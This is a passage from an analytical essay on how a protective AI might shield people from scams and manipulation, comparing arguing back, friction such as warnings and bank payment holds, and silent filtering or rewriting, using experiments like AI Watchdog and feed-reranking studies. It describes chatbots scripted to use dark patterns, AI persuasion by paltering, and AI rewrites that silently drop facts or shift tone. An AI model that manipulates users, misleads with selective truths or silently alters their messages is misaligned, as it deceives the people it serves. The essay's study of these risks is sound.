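A high accuracy score can't show whether people weighed the AI's arguments or simply gave in to them. Suppose the AI argues against 100 advisers, each with a different client, and 90 of the advisers are frauds. If every client gives in, 90 end up right and 10 turn down an honest adviser. If the clients weigh the arguments, 85 of the 90 with a fraudulent adviser might agree with the AI, and 5 of the other 10 might notice that the case against their adviser is weak. Again, 90 clients end up right. To see whether people are judging the arguments, researchers have to look at what happens when the AI is wrong.

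Few experiments test how people respond when the AI is wrong. Rani and colleagues tried their system on the news items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. In the conversations that followed, people who started with a wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, and people who started with a right answer kept it 99% of the time. People who always obeyed the chatbot would have scored as well or better, so these results don't show that participants used good judgment. The honest conversations in the warden study come closer to a test, and some people there made worse decisions with a warden watching. It would help to know how often people read a mistaken note and rejected it.

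People are still somewhat sensitive to the truth, though. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, while arguing for them raised it by only 4.6, partly because the AI sometimes refused or ended up arguing the other side. A protective AI could therefore use only accurate claims and lose little of its influence.

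But the 4.6 points also show that accuracy isn't enough. An argument, like one-sided context, can mislead using only true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and a protective AI could use it against an honest adviser.

### When giving reasons is itself an intrusion

The philosopher George Tsai argues that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. This goes against a common assumption, which Cholbi shares, that reasoning with a person respects her. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out three conditions that Tsai thinks are together sufficient:

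1. The persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
2. The persuader conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently, as she must if the decision is to be her own.

In Tsai's main example, Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programs in philosophy, and another month to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks she will choose badly. He immediately presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, which could all be true, to persuade her to choose law school. He isn't open to her changing his mind.

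A protective AI that argues with the teacher meets the first condition almost by design, because somebody built it expecting people like her to judge badly without it. It meets the third condition if it makes its case against the adviser before she has had time to think about the message.

The obvious reply is that a listener can reject reasons. Galley says persuasion leaves the listener the authority to change her own mind, whereas a manipulator doesn't care how her mind is changed. Claire can read every page of her father's statistics and still choose philosophy. On this view, Peter goes wrong in how he gives his reasons, because he brings too much, too early, and won't listen to hers. He would have been helping if he had thought only that she might have missed a particular article, offered it tentatively, and heard her out. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*,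 likewise argues that the example falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's argument, accepts that persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. It would then matter a great deal whether the teacher had asked her AI to argue with her.

Galley also thinks that declining to argue with someone can be more insulting than arguing. In his example, a professor meets a waitress who rejects vaccines, decides that she can't follow his evidence, and says nothing, though he would happily have given the same evidence to the audience at his lecture. Galley calls this paternalistic because the professor substitutes his own view of her competence for hers. He is writing about moral and political disagreements between people, but his point applies fairly well to AI. An AI treats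 the teacher the same way if it hides the adviser's message because it expects her not to understand an explanation.

The reply succeeds only if the teacher is really able to reject the reasons. Peter has only one evening's worth of statistics, but an AI can produce that many more every time she objects, without tiring. Galley uses the term "subtle deference" for cases in which a persuader expects the listener to appreciate the reasons but leaves her no room to argue back. A person might do this by telling someone to stop arguing and think about what they have been told. An AI could have the same effect while staying polite, just by always giving a longer answer than hers.

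Whether arguing back respects her seems to depend less on whether the AI gives reasons than on how many it gives, how fast, and whether anything she says could change its assessment. If she mentions that her brother has worked at the firm for twenty years, the AI should revise its estimate of the risk, not just look for a rebuttal as Peter would.

### Verdicts, questions and two-sided cases

An AI can give a verdict with reasons: "This is probably a scam, because no regulator lists the firm and the deadline has no source." This is the quickest format to read, and it worked well for Althea's users on the day they saw it. It also makes it easy for a user to accept the conclusion and skip the reasons, which is the pre-emption Lange warned against. One of Althea's users wanted sources without an opinion: "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them."

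Questions leave more of the reasoning to her. The AI might ask how she would get her money out if she needed it in June, or what the adviser said when she asked about fees. This fits Elgin's view that people should be the source of their own judgments, but the evidence that such questions build skill is weak. Rani and colleagues found that guiding questions were associated with better detection of fake news once the chatbot was gone, and with slightly worse detection while it was there. But the questions were also more common in conversations with people who did well before the chatbot said anything, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Althea's step-by-step version also asked people for their own provisional judgments, and they were no more accurate on new claims than people who had only read a verdict. They were still using more of its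 checking strategies ten days later, even though the accuracy didn't last.

A question can also imply an answer. For example, asking "Why would an honest adviser rush you?" accuses the adviser of dishonesty.

The AI could instead set out the best case for the fund next to the best case against it. This would have suited the hiring task, where the honest adviser was discussing real trade-offs and the warden presented only the suspicious reading. It also makes paltering harder, because the innocent explanation of each fact is included. Althea offers a similar feature, a search for the strongest arguments on both sides of a claim, but the experiment didn't test it separately. In the nearest evidence, from Rani and colleagues' study, people did much worse at spotting fakes when the chatbot played devil's advocate. But that finding rests on only six cases, and a devil's advocate attacks whatever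 the person believes rather than laying out both sides.

Giving the cases for and against an offer equal space can mislead the user. If the AI thinks fraud is 95% likely, a balanced layout makes the offer look like a close call. The AI can correct this by stating its estimate, but then it has still given a verdict. That may be acceptable if the user sees both cases before the estimate, since she at least has something to compare it with.

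The right format probably depends on how much time there is. With the transfer due at midnight, a short verdict and the two best reasons for it will help the teacher more than a series of guided questions. But her AI had three weeks before that, and it could have asked her in the first few days what she knew about the adviser. She was less attached to the answer then, and they had nothing yet to argue about.

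### Counter-arguments and the five questions

The user can still reread the adviser's whole message, but a warden's notes change how she reads, since they can arrive after every message and before she replies. It would be easy to let her choose to see the notes only when she asks for them, although she might then ask too late.

She can see that the AI is arguing with her, but the adviser can't and so has no chance to reply, as with a flag. The AI could offer to put an objection to the adviser as a question, such as where the midnight deadline is published. This carries some risk, because a fraudulent adviser would learn which part of the story to fix.

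Arguing back gives the user more reasons than any other level of protection, but she can use only those she has time to check, perhaps three before a midnight deadline.

She can close the conversation at any time, but she will still have heard the argument. The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that a prompt, specific correction can reverse the effect of false claims. If the protective AI made the false claim, she might have no one else to correct it. The AI would then have to correct itself, as it should with context, and tell her which of its conclusions depended on the mistake.

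She also decides what happens to the money. But the AI can always have the last word in the argument, because it can keep replying for as long as she stays. Ben-Moshe's requirement that an interferer give way at some point makes sense here too. The AI could make its case once, answer her objections once, and then stop unless she asks for more or it learns something new.

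## Friction: added steps and delays

Friction leaves the adviser's message as it is and makes one response to it take more time or effort. An AI that holds the teacher's transfer until morning doesn't have to persuade her of anything before midnight, as it would if it relied on arguing with her.

Friction can help a person who is being manipulated in three separate ways. A pause lets pressure fade, so a deadline that frightened her at eleven at night may look odd at breakfast. A required act of reflection, such as writing down whom she is paying and why, makes her think before she goes on and may take only a minute. A delay for checking gives her time to call her brother, for example, or gives the bank time to look into the account that would receive the money.

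An overnight hold could do all of these at once, but each mechanism fails under different conditions. A pause does little for someone who is calm and mistaken, as the teacher may well be after three weeks of friendly conversation. She can't learn a missing fact by reflecting, and time for checking helps only if someone uses it to check.

### A barking dog and a required reply

Designers call a required act of reflection "cognitive forcing." It interrupts people who would otherwise accept a computer's advice automatically, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see the computer's. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more reliably than explanations did. But it also reports that three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations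 in an experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

Their own experiment tested it in longer conversations, where manipulative replies are mixed with helpful ones. They had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris with a chatbot and then use it to research a work presentation about social media. They instructed the chatbot to use a "dark pattern", a technique that steers people against their own interests, in 10 of its 28 replies. It flattered participants, favored a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in a topic nobody had raised, or encouraged something harmful. In one case, it warmly praised a hotel but gave only one flat sentence to a rival that was cheaper and had higher ratings. After each of these 10 replies, participants chose whether to go along with the chatbot.

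AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a second AI model detects one of these patterns. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups.

| Group | What participants got | How often they followed the steer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing | An explanation of the five patterns before the tasks | 60.0% |
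| Briefing with exercise | The same explanation, after which they wrote a manipulative message of their own | 59.3% |
| Warning | A bark, the name of the suspected pattern and a question to consider, all of which they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning with required reply | The same warning, but they had to write an answer before continuing | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. Of the people who got it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the control group. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would protect people best, but the group that had to reply didn't differ significantly from the control group or from the group that could dismiss the warning.

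Thirty people per group is enough to detect a large effect but not to rank the designs. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the benefit of the dismissible warning somewhere between 8 and 28 percentage points. The range for the warning with a required reply is about zero to 18 points, so it may have done nothing or worked nearly as well as the simpler warning. The direct comparison between the two is just as imprecise. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that writing a reply made the warning less effective, but it does count against assuming that more effort brings more protection.

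If the required reply did help less, the number of interruptions might explain why. Based on the detection model's average error rates, the dog would have barked about 13 times in 28 replies, and about 4 of those barks would have come where the researchers had scripted no manipulation. People in the last group therefore had to write about 13 answers while planning a holiday and a presentation, and the system accepted answers of any length. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have used up the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's reply, or that people may have talked themselves into the choice they were already making, but they measured neither.

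The order of events may matter too. In some of the earlier designs, people committed to an answer before the computer could influence them, whereas AI Watchdog's participants wrote theirs after reading the manipulative reply. Before the teacher opens the adviser's message, a protective AI could ask her how much of her pension she is willing to put into any single fund. One such question before a rare, large payment is also far less tiring than 13 in an afternoon, but we can't tell from this experiment how well it would work.

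### Different choices without more recognition

The dismissible warning changed people's choices, but the researchers detected no change in whether people recognised manipulation. Their planned main measure was how often participants clicked a small flag on messages they thought were manipulative. Four out of five people never clicked it. Participants flagged an average of 0.7% to 10.7% of the manipulative messages, depending on their group, with no significant difference between the groups. When asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, the groups gave similar answers, near the middle of a seven-point scale.

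One possible reason is that the measures missed it. The dog had already named the suspected pattern, so clicking a flag on the same message may have seemed pointless. People may also have understood a warning for the few seconds they needed it and forgotten it by the time of the survey. And with groups this small, the study could easily miss a moderate rise in recognition.

Alternatively, the bark may have made people wary of the chatbot's latest suggestion without their working out why, much as Chrome's redesigned certificate warnings did. Such wariness protects people only when the dog is right. Participants also made choices after honest replies, but the compliance figures cover only the manipulated ones, so they can't show whether people were judging the suggestions or just obeying the dog.

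Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor like theirs is a second layer of persuasion on top of the first, and they want independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot. I think the warning that worked was barely friction, since people could dismiss it with a click, and was closer to a well-timed flag with a little context. The experiment therefore supports offering help at the moment of decision more than it supports making the decision harder.

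Nobody paid for the hotel, so nothing real depended on these choices. That could have made people careless about the chatbot's advice or more willing to drop its suggestions. The teacher, by contrast, has a strong stake in believing her adviser.

### Prompts before people post

Field evidence on asking people to pause before they act comes mostly from social media. In a Twitter experiment published in 2022 by Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico, the site asked some users to reconsider tweets that its software flagged as likely to be offensive. Users could edit the tweet, delete it or send it anyway. This group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a comparison group that got no prompts, partly because they wrote fewer later. Twitter also tested a prompt that asked people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. It reported that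 people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt.

These prompts work on a real platform, where people have their own reasons for posting, and the first was tested against a proper comparison group. But 6% is a small effect, and people who open an article may still judge it badly. The prompts also interrupt impulses, such as an angry reply that someone may reconsider within seconds. A short pause may do less for the teacher, who has been moving towards her decision for three weeks.

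The question used in the prompt probably matters as well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which training about emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic, but didn't help them tell true from false unless it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. If the teacher is asked "Are you sure?", she may just repeat what she already believes, but if she is asked "Where did you check that the fund closes tonight?", she may notice that she has no answer.

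### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

WhatsApp has added a pause of this kind to private messaging. Its optional Scam Alert began rolling out on 8 December 2026, after a limited trial that started in August. According to WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2026), a user who turns it on downloads a small model to her phone. The model compares messages from people outside her contacts with patterns in scams that other users have reported, without sending any messages off the phone.

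When WhatsApp's model suspects a scam, the chat pauses before the user can start typing, according to the announcement quoted in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026). The warning shows why the chat might be a scam, where the sender is messaging from and which groups the two have in common. The user can then block and report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted and continue. *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that legitimate messages can also trigger the warning, and that the sender doesn't see it.

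The pause ends as soon as the teacher makes a choice, so the pressure on her has little time to fade. The pause mostly ensures that she sees some context before she answers. That helps with a stranger's demand for a delivery fee, but much less with the adviser. If she saved the adviser's number in the first week, Scam Alert won't examine today's message at all. If she didn't save it but marked the chat as trusted after an early warning, when she had the least evidence to go on, Scam Alert will never flag that chat again.

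This design also makes mistakes hard to count. To protect privacy, Meta receives only approximate totals of how many warnings appeared and what people did next, and it uses these to estimate false alarms. But people who believe a scammer will mark the chat as trusted, as will people with honest correspondents. Suppose 100 warnings appear, 80 of them for real scams. If all 20 people with honest correspondents and 20 of the scammers' targets mark their chats as trusted, counting those chats as false alarms would give 40, when there were only 20. A company that responded by making its model less sensitive would remove protection from the people scammers had deceived most thoroughly.

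In other respects, Scam Alert is unusually open. Meta publishes each version of the model so that outside researchers can test it, though scammers can presumably test their messages against it too. Users can also keep a log on their phones of which messages the model scanned and the result of each scan.

### Holding a suspicious payment

Banks can add friction later, when the money is about to move. British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to process or refuse a payment. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have let them hold some transfers for longer.

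Suppose the teacher orders her transfer on a Monday. To use this power, her bank needs reasonable grounds by the end of Tuesday to suspect that someone else's fraud or dishonesty led to the order. It can then hold the money no later than the end of Friday, and only while it contacts her or a third party, such as the police, to establish whether the payment should go ahead. It must also tell her about the hold and the reasons for it by the end of Tuesday, unless the law forbids that. If the delay causes her any charges or interest, the bank pays them.

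The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) advises banks that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, since even people with regular habits sometimes make one. To delay a payment, a bank needs more than speculation but less than knowledge of fraud. It must release the money once it has established that it should, and not routinely wait until the fourth day. The guidance asks for "appropriate friction" without "unreasonable barriers", and expects that customers will probably need to talk to a person.

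In MoneyAge's *Banks given new powers to tackle threat of fraud*, the minister Tulip Siddiq says the change is meant to provide more time to investigate and a chance to "break the criminal spell that scammers weave." The regulations authorise a delay only for the first purpose, so a bank can't hold the teacher's money just to let her calm down. But while it investigates, it can try to talk her out of paying by another route. Respondents to the regulator's consultation had pointed out that a customer who trusts the fraudster may react to a refusal by sending the money through a different bank.

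There is little evidence on whether the holds work. Seers, reporting for Reuters, puts British losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% in the first full year of the new power. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts these losses at £316 million for the first half of 2026, up another 22%. Losses might have risen faster without the holds, so we can't tell from these totals whether the holds work.

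Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found Britain's policies on these scams reduced losses and brought net benefits in their first year. But the effect of the power to hold payments is hard to separate from that of the main policy, which required banks to reimburse victims and took effect only about three weeks earlier. Having to reimburse customers also gives banks more reason to stop fraud by every other means.

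The evaluators, Frontier Economics, also counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts them by the date a bank closes the claim. UK Finance argues that the evaluators' method misses slow scams whose victims haven't yet realised what happened. HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026) records a parliamentary question to the government in June 2026 requesting the missing figures on how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud it had interrupted. Banks should be able to help answer this, because the regulator told them to record the grounds, length and outcome of every hold.

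Even a well-run hold would work much better against some scams than others. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour, and a one-day hold could give them enough time to discover the lie. Other scams develop over weeks. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, according to UK Finance. Holding each payment would give them several chances to discover the fraud, but those chances aren't independent, since someone who has explained away the first hold will probably explain away the second the same way. Ten holds that each had a one in five chance of exposing the fraud would therefore probably expose it less often than the nine times in ten expected if they were independent.

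Recent losses loosely fit this pattern. UK Finance (2026) reports that losses from impersonation scams, in which a criminal may pose as the victim's bank or the police, fell to record lows in 2025, while investment and romance scams grew. Impersonators often rely on rushing their victims. UK Finance credits the fall to the industry's spending on prevention and to better-informed customers, and its figures don't separate out the effect of the holds.

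### Is a delay neutral?

Friction can seem like the fairest way to intervene. A hold adds no facts, arguments or verdict, so it can't mislead the teacher the way one-sided context can, and she will still have the same choice tomorrow.

An overnight hold on a transfer slows only one of a person's options. She has to wait until morning to send the money, but she can keep it where it is without any delay, even though leaving her savings in a poor fund could also be a mistake. Whoever chooses which option to slow down has already judged which one is more likely to be wrong.

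Delays also burden some people more than others. A retired teacher with a free morning can take the bank's call, but a nurse on a twelve-hour shift may not be able to, and someone buying a house may have to pay today. The regulator's guidance limits British banks' liability to direct charges and interest. It specifically excludes an investment that a customer missed because of the hold, so the teacher bears that loss if the adviser is honest.

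A delay that lasts past a deadline has the same effect as a refusal. If the fund really closes at midnight, a two-hour hold that starts at noon still leaves the teacher ten hours to buy in, but a hold until the next morning would block the investment, even though her AI would be calling it a delay.

If the adviser invented the deadline, the hold may expose this, because a fraudster will probably still offer her a place in the fund tomorrow. That is useful evidence, but she could get it with less trouble by phoning the fund at noon.

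Friction isn't neutral, but the adviser's deadline had already put pressure on the teacher by making it hard to take the time to check. A short hold gives her some of that time back. She may also welcome it, because someone with a persuasive caller on the line can find it hard to say "I don't trust you" and much easier to say that her bank always makes her wait two hours.

That excuse works only if the delay is uniform. Suppose her AI holds every first payment above £5,000 to a new recipient for two hours. The hold then implies no accusation against the adviser. Nor does it imply that she in particular can't be trusted with money, which is the kind of insult Cornell objects to. It also can't fall more heavily on older women because somebody's model rates them as gullible. British law instead allows longer holds only on suspicion. This spares most honest payments, but a customer whose payment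 is held learns that her bank thinks somebody has fooled her.

Uniform delays have drawbacks. If one such payment in 500 is fraudulent, 499 people wait unnecessarily for each fraudulent payment delayed. Fraudsters can also plan around a known rule by splitting a payment into smaller ones or starting the pressure two hours earlier. An exception for emergencies would help the house buyer, but fraudsters would soon learn to tell people to claim one. Still, a two-hour wait is a minor inconvenience for most people, who rarely send a large sum to someone new. I think there is a good case for the delay if people know the rule in advance and can change it when nobody is hurrying them.

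### The five questions and the clock

The teacher can reread the adviser's message during the hold. Her money stays in her account, though she can't spend it, and under the British guidance it should keep earning interest while the bank investigates.

People will usually notice a hold, but an app can easily hide the reason for it. It could show "Processing" for six hours without mentioning suspected fraud. The British rule prevents this by requiring notice, but the notice can come as late as the end of the next business day, so someone with a midnight deadline might not learn the reason until the deadline had passed.

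People can't tell from a delay or an added step why it is there, so its usefulness depends on the information that comes with it. The regulator expects a bank to tell customers enough to understand the risk and why the bank is suspicious. The teacher can check a location and a list of shared groups, as in Scam Alert, more easily than the name of a manipulative tactic.

Friction's biggest weakness is that she may not be able to undo it easily. She can dismiss a prompt or a paused chat with a tap, but she can shorten a bank's hold only by helping the bank finish its enquiries. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the bank can apologise and refund her charges, but it can't reopen a fund that has since closed.

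Who makes the final decision depends on what happens when the delay ends. A British bank may still refuse the payment after a hold, on the same conditions as before. The teacher's own AI could send the transfer at eight in the morning unless she cancels it, which would let her decision from last night stand. It could instead drop the transfer unless she confirms it by then, but she could lose the investment by oversleeping.

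## Silent filtering

The teacher at least notices when her AI holds a transfer. With silent filtering, she might not know that the adviser had written. This spares her from reading warnings and answering questions, but it also keeps her from using what she knows about the adviser to correct the AI.

### Scoring, comparing and hiding

A typical filter uses a model to score how harmful each message is likely to be, then hides, moves down a list or rewrites any message that scores above a threshold. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of such filters, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, software scored posts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity" almost as soon as people had written them. For half of the users, the software hid posts that scored 0.70 or more from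 the news feed, along with any notifications about them. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts.

Users in the first trial could see that it hid comments. A switch above the discussion was set to "Filter Comments", and anyone could change it to "All Comments" to read what had been hidden, much as they could open a spam folder. The second trial hid posts without a trace, because a news feed has no expected length and nobody can notice a gap in it. Similarly, the teacher would notice that a message from the adviser was missing from her inbox only if she was expecting one.

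However, people changed the switch in under 1% of the cases in which it appeared, so an inspectable filter may in practice be nearly as invisible as one that leaves no trace. The difference matters on the rare occasions when someone has a reason to look, for example when the adviser phones to ask why she hasn't replied.

Neither trial changed how often people visited Nextdoor, how much they read or what they wrote, including the number of offensive posts. Grüning and Katsaros suspect that people can't learn from an intervention they don't know about. They point to an earlier Facebook study in which people who were told that the site had removed their comment wrote fewer such comments afterwards, while silent filtering had no effect. The filter may also have changed little because it had little to remove. By the trial's averages, only about one in 1,700 of the posts that unfiltered users viewed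 was offensive.

Silence is partly an advantage for a protective AI, because a fraudster who isn't notified has no hint that he should reword his message. But an honest adviser also gets no chance to explain the deadline, and the teacher learns nothing about scams.

### What reordering a feed does to people

The best experiments on AI filtering concern political hostility on social media. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran one without the platform's help, reported in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that rearranged each person's feed before it appeared.

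In their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four counted as polarizing. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed polarizing posts far down the feed for one group and left a comparison group's feed unchanged. In a parallel experiment, it inserted such posts at random positions in the feed.

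The first treatment cut people's exposure to polarizing posts by 91%. At the end of the experiment, they rated the opposing party 2.11 points warmer on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more polarizing posts rated it 2.48 points colder. In surveys taken while scrolling, the first treatment lowered anger by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, but these effects were gone by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or interacted with posts.

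About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking." She added that the team chose not to remove any posts because it was concerned about censorship. Users who scrolled far enough could still see the demoted posts.

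Because people didn't notice the filtering, they were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which makes the experiment more reliable. But the same extension made one group warmer and another colder, and it was hard for users to tell which version they had. If a filter got a new owner, or its designers revised their view of what counts as harmful, users would have little chance of finding out from their feeds.

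*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea for longer. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with their feeds either altered by one of five systems or left unchanged. Two systems only reordered posts. The other three replaced political posts or inserted new ones, such as news from a range of credible sources.

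Together, the five systems reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they rated their own party lower. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the system that added news and one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these systems may have crowded out posts people valued. Participants' knowledge of the news didn't detectably improve, even in the group that was shown more news.

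Someone who wants to feel less angry at her opponents may not want to like her own party less, and if the system is invisible, she has no chance to say so. The effects were also small, though the researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

These experiments show that an AI can change attitudes a little by changing what people see. They provide much less evidence about manipulation, because most polarizing posts are probably sincere and none of the systems tried to judge whether a sender was deceiving anyone. Unlike hiding a post because its claims are false, hiding one because it expresses distrust of the other party means applying somebody's view of healthy politics.

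### Taking the pressure out of the words

A filter can also deliver the adviser's message with its wording changed. MALLET, a system described in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026), does this for news. One model estimates the shares of six emotions in a text, which add up to 1, and the system adds the shares for anger, fear and surprise to get a "stimulus score". A language model is then instructed to rewrite the text in milder words while keeping every fact, name and number.

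On 800 news texts, the average score fell by 13%, or by 19% when the system also added a sentence of background. World news hardly changed. Inoshita attributes this to words like "explosion" and "attack", which state what happened, so an editor can't soften them without losing the facts. The pressure of the adviser's midnight deadline also comes from the claim itself, so a rewriter must either leave the pressure in or delete information the teacher needs if the deadline is real.

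Inoshita used a second model to check whether the new versions contradicted the old ones. It found contradictions in 1.9% of the plain rewrites and 3.6% of those with added background. But the check tests only whether the rewrite follows from the original. If the adviser's message mentioned a 3% exit fee and the rewrite left it out, the rewrite would still pass, though a separate measure of similarity in meaning might fall slightly. No human readers took part, so nobody knows whether the milder versions help people decide. MALLET does keep the original text available.

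AI systems do leave things out when they rewrite text. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a language model revised an essay about self-driving cars and dropped their drawbacks. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed texts along a chain a hundred times, and 96% of the anxious ones were still anxious at the end. When an AI then prepared the texts for human readers, that share fell to 27%, and more than half had become hopeful, although nobody had asked for a more cheerful tone. If the teacher's brother writes that he is frightened for her savings, an AI that changes texts in this way could turn a useful warning into mild encouragement.

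An AI is also a poor judge of how well its own rewriting works. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), human readers rated headlines as less biased after an AI revised them, but language models playing the part of readers overestimated the benefit.

A tool can rewrite content and tell users that it has. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes posts according to filters its users write and marks every item it changes. One man recovering from binge-eating disorder wanted to see his friends' photographs without the food. The extension can blur the plates or repaint them in an impressionist style while leaving the people unchanged. In two user studies, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh found that this approach gave people a greater sense of safety and control.

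The technology works as well without the marks. *Social-Annotate* (2026), a research tool that can rewrite whole posts, offers an "aware" mode and a "blind" mode in which users don't know that anything has changed. A general warning wouldn't be enough either. In *Outer Limits* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 219 people posts they had constructed and placed inside the ordinary Reddit interface. They found no significant difference between how people perceived these posts and genuine ones, even among participants they had warned in advance. Even if the teacher had agreed in January to let her AI soften messages, she couldn't tell in March which sentences were the adviser's.

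### Why unseen mistakes persist

In the earlier flagging example, 20 of the 24 messages that the AI flagged in a month were honest. The teacher could read all 24 and find the false alarms. If the AI hid them instead, she would see only the other 976 messages, including one manipulative message that the AI missed. She could report that mistake, but not the other 20, because she would never see the honest messages that the AI hid.

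Each of the teacher's complaints is therefore evidence that the filter is too lenient, and nothing she sees can show that it is too strict. A company that adjusted its filter in response to complaints would keep tightening it. She will still discover some false alarms, because a friend who gets no answer may call. Strangers are less likely to call, so the mistakes that last longest will tend to involve people she doesn't know yet.

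A filter learns whether a message was honest only if it lets the message through, just as a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies the general problem and proves that a system which retrains only on what it accepted can end up as far from the correct model as its settings allow.

Their proof uses a very simple case, which can be restated in terms of messages. Suppose that 90 of every 100 messages come from new accounts and 10 from old ones, and that all of them are honest. The filter estimates the chance that a message is honest as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where x is 1 for an old account and −1 for a new one. The number θ, which can't be negative, is how heavily the account's age counts. The filter lets a message through if θx is zero or more.

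Training picks the θ with the smallest average penalty for wrong estimates. Over all the messages, that penalty is

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The penalty rises as θ rises, so the best setting is zero, at which the filter treats both kinds of account alike and hides nothing. But if θ starts slightly above zero, the filter hides every message from a new account. It then trains only on the other 10 messages, where the penalty is log(1 + e^(−θ)). This falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The filter now hides 90 honest messages out of 100, and none of these mistakes appear in the data its designers can see.

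Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the information available about rejected cases, along with a range for how likely each one is to be good, and training for the worst case within that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that would have been learned from complete data. The bound is loose if the range is wide, and the range narrows only with outside knowledge or more feedback. A protective AI could get some feedback by flagging a few borderline messages each month and delivering them instead of hiding them, though some of them would be manipulative.

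Appeals are another source of evidence. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong. If it had promised an error rate of 3%, it would have broken that promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not genuine corrections.

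Nobody appeals against a silent filter, so appeals establish a minimum of zero mistakes, however many the filter actually makes. As Agarwal and colleagues stress, the absence of a contradiction doesn't show that the system works well. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring large platforms to notify authors when they remove or demote a post. Authors can then contest the decision, but the people who would have read the post still aren't told.

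Outsiders can look for errors too, if the decisions are public. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can see the moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that carried a label although most annotators judged them safe. They included film stills, album covers, and body art that software had apparently mistaken for self-harm. The study also found that, in a random set of posts, only 6 of the 27 that should have had a label had one. Researchers could run a similar check on the teacher's inbox only if her AI kept a record of what it hid and she agreed to share it.

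### Could a better filter recognise manipulation?

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about a far more capable filter in an online discussion of Christiano's story about advanced AI going wrong. Dai asked how people in the story would avoid manipulative messages without limiting their contact to people and AIs they trusted.

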